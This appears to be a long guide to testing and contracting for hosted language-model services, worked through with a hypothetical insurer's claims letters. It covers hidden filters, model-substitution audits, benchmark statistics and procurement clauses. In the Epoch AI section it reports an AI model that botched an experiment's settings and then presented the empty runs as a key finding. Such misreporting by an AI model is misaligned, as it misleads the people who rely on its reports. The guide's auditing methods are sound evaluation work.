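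Anthropic at first hid one restriction from users, which made Fable 5 less effective on some requests about developing advanced AI. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release the model sooner. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 as well and return a reason through the API. An insurer would almost never have encountered the hidden restriction, but a laboratory testing how well Fable 5 does AI research could have encountered it constantly and published a misleading score.

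Filters can also change after a test. On June 30, Anthropic announced a stricter filter that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A coding score from early June may therefore overstate the performance customers got in July.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with the fallback switched on when it ranked the model first in its index. The score is therefore for two models combined. That is fair, since customers buy the combination, but their requests may trigger the filters more or less often than the test questions did. Claude Opus 5 has a similar fallback for cybersecurity, though it triggers less often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so a claims letter about a ransomware attack might trigger them. If 5% of Harbour's letters went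 to a model that was ten points less accurate, overall accuracy would fall by half a point. Harbour can count these letters if the API reports each fallback.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's customers had problems in August 2025 that nobody at the company intended. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traces them to three bugs.

From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how traffic was spread between servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A faulty setting introduced on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. A software update at about the same time exposed a bug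 that could exclude the most probable next word from the model's options.

The misrouting affected some customers more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misdirected message. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%. A tester could therefore have measured a properly working model while Harbour was getting a faulty one.

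Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also hides such faults. Suppose a misdirected request cut Claude's accuracy on a claims letter from 84% to 64%. Average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 3.2 points if 16% were. The standard error on Harbour's 400 letters is about 1.8 points, so Harbour could not detect the smaller drop and could easily miss the larger one.

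Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm that, although a company with something to hide would probably not have published so much detail about its own mistakes.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Accuracy is a crude way to detect a changed model, because two models can give quite different answers and still get the same score. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and a trusted reference copy, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.

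The tester then needs a way to say how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character, so "storm" and "stork" match at four. The distance between the two sets of answers is

(average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

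If the same model produced both sets, the three averages will be equal except for luck, and the distance will be close to zero.

For example, Harbour asks what caused the damage described in an ambiguous letter. The reference copy answers "storm" 80% of the time and "flood" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. For simplicity, identical answers count as 1 and different answers as 0. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two service answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

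Harbour sees only a sample of answers. Suppose it collects ten from each source and gets eight storms from the reference copy and five from the service. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, the distance is about 0.09. To find out whether chance could produce that distance, Harbour pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates the distance again. Repeating this thousands of times shows what distances to expect when the source makes no difference.

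In this case, 35% of shuffles give a distance of 0.09 or more, so Harbour has no real evidence of a difference. Testers often set the threshold at a distance that no more than 5% of shuffles reach. To meet that threshold, Harbour would need a split as uneven as ten storms against three. With 100 answers from each source and a split of 80 storms against 50, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a distance as large as the one observed.

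Gao and colleagues pooled 25 prompts, with about ten answers to each. In simulations, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies, and Meta's published weights served as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

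In those 11 cases, the provider may have used different software or made a mistake in the settings, so the results don't prove that anyone cheated. They don't prove that the service was worse either, because on a coding test the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Still, some distances were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

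Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the audit, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication. The code and the Llama weights are public, so a sceptic could repeat the method.

One of the failed endpoints belonged to Fireworks AI, whose 2026 terms forbid benchmarking. The company could argue that the ban covers a check like this one, even though the check produces no quality score.

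### Ranking each answer against the original

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service. They run the original model on their own computer, collect 100 answers to the same prompt, and use the model to score all 101 answers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, the model ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high.

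The tester then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 63 of them, its position is 0.63. When the service runs the original model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 30 of the 100 positions were above 0.9 instead of about 10, the service would probably be running something else. A standard statistical test measures how uneven the spread is.

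Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the kernel test, limiting each test to 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of the original model's answers that they replaced with answers from a compressed version, from none to all. The table gives the chance of detection, averaged over these mixtures.

| Compressed model | Rank-based test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
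| Llama, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |

Both tests allow a 5% false alarm rate, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance. Neither could reliably detect the milder 8-bit compression.

The rank-based test was less sensitive to trivial differences than the kernel test. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the kernel test found a difference every time because a missing space at the start of each answer shifted every character by one position. After they put the space back, the kernel test found a difference only 21% of the time, about as often as the rank-based test.

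### Simpler checks often fail

Cai and colleagues tried several methods on models with compressed weights, including some that a buyer might think of first.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | It usually knew its family and developer, but gave its size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time |
| Training a program to tell the two versions' answers apart | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
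| Comparing scores on standard benchmarks | Usually very close |
| Kernel test on smaller models | Less than a 20% chance of detection |
| Kernel test on larger models, with a fifth of the answers replaced | About 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate |

The second method used 10,000 training answers for each version. An earlier study with the same set-up identified entirely different models about 98% of the time, so this approach can detect when a provider swaps in a different model but not when it compresses the same one.

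The kernel test did much worse here than in Gao and colleagues' simulations. The two papers used different kinds of compression, and Gao and colleagues had also found the test weaker against some changes than others, so a buyer can't assume the test has 77% power in general.

Cai and colleagues got the clearest signal from log probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each token it produced. Even mild compression changes them. But testers can use them only if the service reveals them. In March 2025, Anthropic revealed none, while OpenAI gave them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. Testers also need the original model's log probabilities for comparison, and small differences in hardware and software can change those values too.

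### Honest providers with different settings

All these tests risk accusing an honest provider. Two companies may run the same weights but give different answers because they use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words or system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reduces this risk by running the original model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. It then sets the threshold high enough that an honest provider's answers would rarely be flagged under any of them.

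This precaution makes substitution much harder to detect. With the same allowance for honest variation and 200 requests, adapted versions of the kernel and rank-based tests had no chance of detecting a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

*API-TAIL* looks for occasional use of a substitute model, which adds a few very odd answers, whereas a change of settings shifts all the answers together. It measures how surprising each answer is under the original model, then removes most of the shared shift by finding the single temperature at which the answers as a group look most normal. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected and raises an alarm if there are too many.

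When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. Across 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. These are good results, but the company tested its own method against its own adaptations of other methods.

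The test also had a serious weakness when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected a 10% replacement and caught a 25% replacement only 7% of the time. A provider that wanted to save money discreetly might well choose an older release of the same model.

### When only the vendor has the original

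The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both require the original weights, so they can't check Claude, GPT or any other closed model. The kernel test needs only a trusted source of answers. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the developer's own API can serve as that source.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this approach on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. *KBF* (2026) instead identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate, since a method with a 17% rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

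If Harbour buys directly from the vendor, it has no separate source to compare with. It can instead save a sample of answers on the day it signs the contract and later use the kernel test to compare new answers with them. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a way to detect change.

Cai and colleagues cite an early study of such drift, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou tracked changes in ChatGPT in 2023. Critics objected that the study treated changes in behavior as changes in ability. For example, a model that starts writing amounts in a new format can fail an exact-match test even if it reads claims letters as well as before.

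Chauvin and colleagues have since made it much cheaper to watch for changes. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely next token, and look for prompts where two words are almost tied as the most likely start of the response. Tiny rounding differences then make the model start sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the same word appears every time.

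They first collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If the two words are still equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method relies on the first word the model produces, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning before the answer.

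Harbour can't tell from such a sensitive alarm whether the service has become worse. In laboratory trials, the method often detected a single step of extra training, which might not change how the model reads even one claims letter. To find out, Harbour would have to run its own letters through the service again after an alarm.

No comparison with earlier answers can show that the original service was as advertised. Suppose a vendor publishes a score of 90% for its full model but sells a compressed version from the first day. Harbour's saved sample would come from the compressed version, and every later check would show no change.

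An independent tester could partly close this gap by publishing the model's score along with a set of ordinary prompts and the model's answers to them. Harbour could then send the same prompts and compare the answers. The prompts need not come from the benchmark, so publishing them wouldn't spoil the test. If the tester and customers could use the same settings, this comparison might reveal a difference like the one between the o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and the o3 it later sold.

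A dishonest provider might also treat audit requests differently from ordinary traffic. A failed check would still be informative, but a pass would then be weak evidence about the answers other customers get.

Cai and colleagues think trusted hardware offers the strongest protection. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and give the customer signed evidence of which software and weights they loaded. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the volume of output by less than 3%. A tester could publish the fingerprint of the weights it tested, and Harbour could confirm that its requests ran on the same weights, without either seeing them. Both would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the vendor would have to agree to offer the service. The signed evidence would also have to cover any filter that sends requests to another model. Otherwise, Harbour could verify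 the weights and still get some answers from a different model.

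## Buyers' own tests and the contract terms that protect them

If the contract allows it, Harbour Mutual can send its claims letters through a service before buying to see how well the service reads them, even without knowing exactly which model the vendor runs. The score will apply only to Harbour's kind of work, but that is the work Harbour cares about, and the vendor can't choose the test letters.

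### Designing the test

Harbour has 400 old letters with known answers. It should use 200 to write and adjust its prompt and save the other 200 for the final test. If staff keep rewriting the prompt until the model does well on certain letters, the score on those letters will overstate how well it does on other letters, just as the highest-scoring of ten model versions usually looks better than it is.

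The letters should be a random sample of recent work, because people who pick test cases from memory tend to pick the strange ones. But a random sample may contain too few of the letters that cause trouble. If one letter in 20 is handwritten, 200 random letters will include only about ten. Harbour could instead test 40 handwritten letters and 160 typed ones. If the model reads 60% of the handwritten letters and 85% of the typed ones correctly, its raw score is 80%. Weighted to match Harbour's actual mix, the score would be 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 85%, or about 84%.

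Before staff see any answers, they should agree on how to score them, including whether "about 1,200 euros" is correct and whether a blank is as bad as a wrong amount. A clerk will notice a blank, but a wrong amount may lead to a wrong payment. If staff decide later, they may choose the rule that favours the model they already like. They should also write down how large a lead would justify paying more.

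A simple program can check amounts of money. If Harbour also wants the model to draft replies to claimants, people will have to grade the drafts, and they may grade a draft more generously if they know a famous model wrote it. A colleague who isn't grading should remove the models' names, put every draft in the same format, shuffle the drafts, and reveal which model wrote each one only after the grades are final. This reduces the bias but may not remove it, because some graders will still recognize a model's style.

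### How many letters are enough

If a model reads 80% of 200 letters correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many letters.

| Letters tested | 95% margin at 80% correct | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |
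| 2,000 | ±1.8 points | 0.15% |

The last column is for rare but expensive mistakes, such as adding a zero to a claim. A model that made such a mistake in 3% of letters would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 letters, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If Harbour receives 50,000 letters a year, a 3% rate would mean 1,500 such mistakes, so finding none in 100 letters gives little reassurance.

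To compare two models, Harbour should give both the same letters. Suppose both are right on 142 of the 200 and both are wrong on 22. Model A alone is right on 24, and model B alone on 12. A scores 83% and B scores 77%. Only the 36 letters that just one model got right help to separate them. If the models were equally good, each of those letters would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would be about 0.07.

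That result is borderline. If the two models cost the same, Harbour should choose A. If A costs twice as much, testing more letters would be worthwhile. The same pattern on 400 letters, 48 against 24, would have a probability below 0.01.

Repeating the test on the same letters helps less than adding new ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always reads 60% of letters correctly and gets each of the others right half the time. Its average accuracy is 80%. One run of 200 letters has a margin of 5.5 points, and averaging five runs reduces it to 3.9. Running 1,000 different letters once costs about the same in fees as the five runs and gives a margin of 2.5. If Harbour treated five runs of 200 letters as 1,000 different letters, it would claim a margin of 2.5 points when the true one is 3.9. Repeats are still useful for finding letters the model reads inconsistently.

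### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, which checked OpenAI's FrontierMath scores, has also tested models on its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in the first round, in October 2026, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee. A model's score was the share of those points it met, and 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

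Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 65%. They warn that 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Harbour could make the same mistake in its own test.

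Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. The index and the trial therefore roughly agreed in October.

In November, results on Epoch AI's own work did not match the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six recent models, including newer versions from both companies. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of the index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. A buyer who relied on the index would have treated the two leaders as interchangeable and perhaps picked the cheaper one, which could have been a serious mistake for Epoch AI's work.

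The trial has weaknesses that Harbour can avoid. Before the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That suits a study of what models still can't do, but it helps explain why no model passed any task. Harbour should keep easy letters in its test because it has to process those too.

The number of tasks was also small. Suppose the November round again had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two leaders varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 13 points, so a 17-point lead would be convincing. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20, and the same lead could be due to chance.

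Another test that month produced a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, which they wrote with 14 specialist data suppliers. They thought Astra was bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". Both rankings may be right for the tasks tested, but neither test included claims letters. Harbour can use the results to choose which models to try, but should decide between them by testing them on its own letters.

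Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If Harbour uses a model to grade draft replies, it should choose one it is not testing, and staff should check a sample of the grades.

### What the vendor receives during a test

Harbour has to send all 200 letters to the vendor's servers to test a hosted model, so even a private test carries a risk of contamination. Harbour keeps the answer key, which limits the damage, but anyone who reads a letter can usually work out the amount claimed. The letters also contain claimants' names, addresses and injuries. Harbour can replace the names and addresses with invented ones, but it can't disguise every detail without changing the task.

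Vendors can make two easily confused promises about this data. A vendor that promises not to train on customers' data may still store the letters and let its staff read some of them. A vendor that accepts a no-retention term agrees not to keep prompts and answers once it has replied. Harbour should read the exceptions, which might cover requests that a filter flags as misuse, records the law requires, or features that need stored files. It should also check that the promise binds any other company that runs the model for the vendor.

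A strict no-retention term doesn't stop the vendor from noticing that a customer is running a test and giving it special treatment. If the vendor broke its promise, Harbour would probably never find out, because it can't inspect the servers. The term gives Harbour grounds to sue and gives an honest vendor a clear rule, but it doesn't prove that the vendor has deleted the letters.

Harbour can look for signs of a leak by collecting fresh letters before each new test. Suppose a new version of the model scores 92% on the old 200 letters and 84% on 200 new ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 75 tests. The new letters might be harder, so Harbour should also run both sets through the old version if the vendor still offers it. If the old version does equally well on both sets, Harbour should stop using the old letters.

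### Terms a private buyer can seek

The most important term is permission to test, which should cover automated tests before and during the contract and expressly override any ban elsewhere in the vendor's policies. Harbour also needs permission to show the results to its consultants, auditors and insurance regulator. It may be willing to give up the right to publish them, but it should not sign a contract that stops it from telling a regulator how often the system misreads claims.

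Harbour can also ask for a paid pilot, with a right to leave if the model fails agreed acceptance criteria. Suppose the model must read at least 160 of 200 letters correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 84% would fail about 5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 76% would pass about 11% of the time. If Harbour can't accept that risk of accepting the weaker model, it should use more letters or a higher pass mark. A higher pass mark would also reject more good models, so the vendor may prefer the longer test.

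A pilot is of little use if the vendor changes the model soon afterward, so the contract should name a dated version of the model, along with any system prompt and filters the vendor controls. Vendors will still retire hosted versions eventually. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Customers had 61 days' notice, but the notice did not show whether the new model would do their work.

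Zava suggests that buyers ask for a period when both versions are available, so they can run the same cases through each and reject a replacement that fails. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to close on the same day in November, and customers who had built their tests in those tools would have had to rebuild them. Harbour should therefore keep its letters, script and scoring rule on its own computers.

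The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing a version Harbour uses. Harbour can't rely on the vendor to catch every fault, so it should still run its own tests for unannounced changes.

A performance warranty is harder to get, though a vendor has less reason to refuse one after a successful pilot. The parties could tie the warranty to Harbour's prompt, the fixed version and a monthly sample of 200 new letters. If the vendor had to pay whenever the score fell below 80%, a model with a true accuracy of 84% would have a nearly even chance of triggering a payment by bad luck at least once a year. If the vendor paid only after two bad months in a row, that chance would fall to about 3%. Harbour would then wait longer for a remedy when the model really had become worse, but that seems a reasonable concession for a term that a good vendor might accept.

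A small insurer may not get all of this. If Harbour has to choose, it should insist on the right to test. The vendor gives up very little by granting it, and without it Harbour couldn't show that the model had failed a pilot or breached a warranty.

### What US federal buyers require

The US government can demand more. Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), gives federal agencies instructions for buying AI. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy across the government. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to renewals after that date. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products that merely include some AI, such as a word processor.

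In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs that many agencies use, issued a contract clause for language models. The clause took effect on October 19. The GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing rules that it can use before completing formal rulemaking.

| | M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies must test products before purchase where practicable, and contracts must allow regular tests afterwards | The government may run automated benchmarks on the system as its users have it |
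| Harmful changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice before new AI features | The contractor must report them within seven days of identifying them |
| New versions | The memo encourages agencies to require performance standards, or a return to the old version if the new one fails | Reasonable efforts to give access to old and new versions together, for 30 days (major) or 15 days (minor) |
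| Government data | No training of commercial AI on non-public data without the agency's consent | Permanent deletion at the end of the contract, including copies, backups and fine-tuned weights, unless the government directs otherwise |

Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" test results. That protects an official who wants to warn a colleague, but it doesn't give the agency a right to publish. The memo also tells agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data, which the vendor should not be able to access. The vendor's servers have to process any questions sent to a hosted model, so an agency can't follow that advice literally unless the vendor agrees to run the model where the vendor can't see the data. The memo suggests a test environment on government-owned systems, but a vendor may be unwilling to put a closed model there.

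The GSA clause lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. A vendor could fairly worry that officials would use these powers against it because they dislike the political content of its model's answers. A private buyer can include a right to test in its contract without adopting the government's list of criteria.

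The GSA's AI contract clause generally takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. When it applies, the clause should therefore override a benchmarking ban such as Fireworks AI's. The GSA proposed this precedence in its first draft in March 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted, and kept it after two rounds of public comment.

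Some of the clause's protections are weaker than they appear. The seven days start when the contractor identifies a harmful change, so an agency may hear about the change only after it has done damage. A contractor that resells another company's model may not control when that company withdraws it. In that case, Zava explains, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it becomes available. Harbour would face the same problem if it bought a claims product from a small firm that used Claude, so it should ask to see the notice the firm receives from Anthropic.

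### When the contract bars testing

If a vendor refuses to allow any test, Harbour can sometimes test the underlying model. A claims product may run on a version of Claude that Harbour can buy directly. If that version reads only 60% of Harbour's letters correctly, the vendor has to explain how its product does better. But the product's own prompts, settings and perhaps a database can make its answers better or worse than the model's. Among the legal research tools that the Stanford academics tested, Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4 without a legal database, while Westlaw's tool was not. Testing the underlying model would not have revealed this difference between the products.

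The substitute is closer when the vendor, like Fireworks AI, only hosts a model with public weights, because Harbour can run the same weights itself. Harbour will learn how well the model reads letters, but not how fast the vendor's service is, how often the service fails, or whether the vendor has compressed the weights.

Harbour might also ask the vendor to run the test. M-25-22 lets agencies do this if they monitor the test closely and get enough detail for someone to verify the results or, if practicable, reproduce them. Harbour would send 200 letters without the answers, have the vendor process them while a Harbour employee watched, and do the grading itself. The vendor could still use its most expensive settings or quietly prepare the system for insurance letters, so the contract should require the same settings after the sale.

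The last option is to buy from a vendor that permits tests, though Harbour may then give up a better product. Suppose it measures the open vendor's model at 80% and guesses from public benchmarks that the closed vendor's model would reach 83%. If Harbour is confident in that guess, the closed vendor is the better choice on accuracy alone. But public benchmarks didn't show most of the 17-point gap that Epoch AI found in its own work, and Harbour couldn't properly measure whether its guess about the closed model was right or whether the model later became worse. A guessed three-point advantage might make up for that in a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, but not in a system that affects payments to claimants.

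### Why private results stay private

Many companies may have tested the same model before Harbour does, and Harbour will probably see none of their results. A company that publishes its results helps its competitors, as Guha and colleagues noted of law firms, and may break its contract. If Harbour announced that its system misread 16% of letters, a claimant's lawyer could also use the figure in court, even if clerks had corrected every mistake. Harbour might be just as reluctant to publish a good result if rivals could learn from it how Harbour had cut its costs.

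Preparing results for outsiders also takes work. Harbour's staff know what its 200 letters look like and why they counted certain answers as wrong, but outsiders need a careful explanation and some examples. The vendor may have replaced the model by the time lawyers approve the text.

Insurers could avoid some of these problems by testing together. Ten companies with 200 letters each would have 2,000, enough to reduce the margin of error on a score of 80% from 5.5 points to about 1.8 for that pool of letters. They could share the cost of a good scoring program and exchange results without publishing them. A vendor that refused the group would risk ten sales, rather than the one it would risk by refusing Harbour alone, so the group could make permission to test, and to share the results among members, a condition of buying.

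Each insurer in the pool would still need to see its own results separately, which for Harbour means 200 letters. If the model's accuracy varied between insurers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the pooled average could easily be 5 points too high or too low for Harbour, however many letters the group used. The group would also be sending the vendor 2,000 letters at once, so a leak would spoil everyone's test. Members could reduce that risk by replacing some of the letters each year.

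Insurers compete with each other, so their lawyers would have to keep prices and business plans out of the discussions. The group would also have to decide whom to admit. If only the ten largest insurers saw the results, smaller ones would be no better informed. The members could keep the scores to themselves for a few months and then publish them, if they had negotiated the right to publish before the first test. Other buyers would get old results, but they could at least see which vendors had allowed the test.

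US agencies already have a limited arrangement of this kind. M-25-22 told the GSA to build an online collection of purchasing tools and advice that only executive agencies can use. The memo suggests agencies contribute standard contract clauses and negotiated prices. If they also added their test results, a small agency could learn from a large one's trial before signing, but a private insurer would still have no access to the results.
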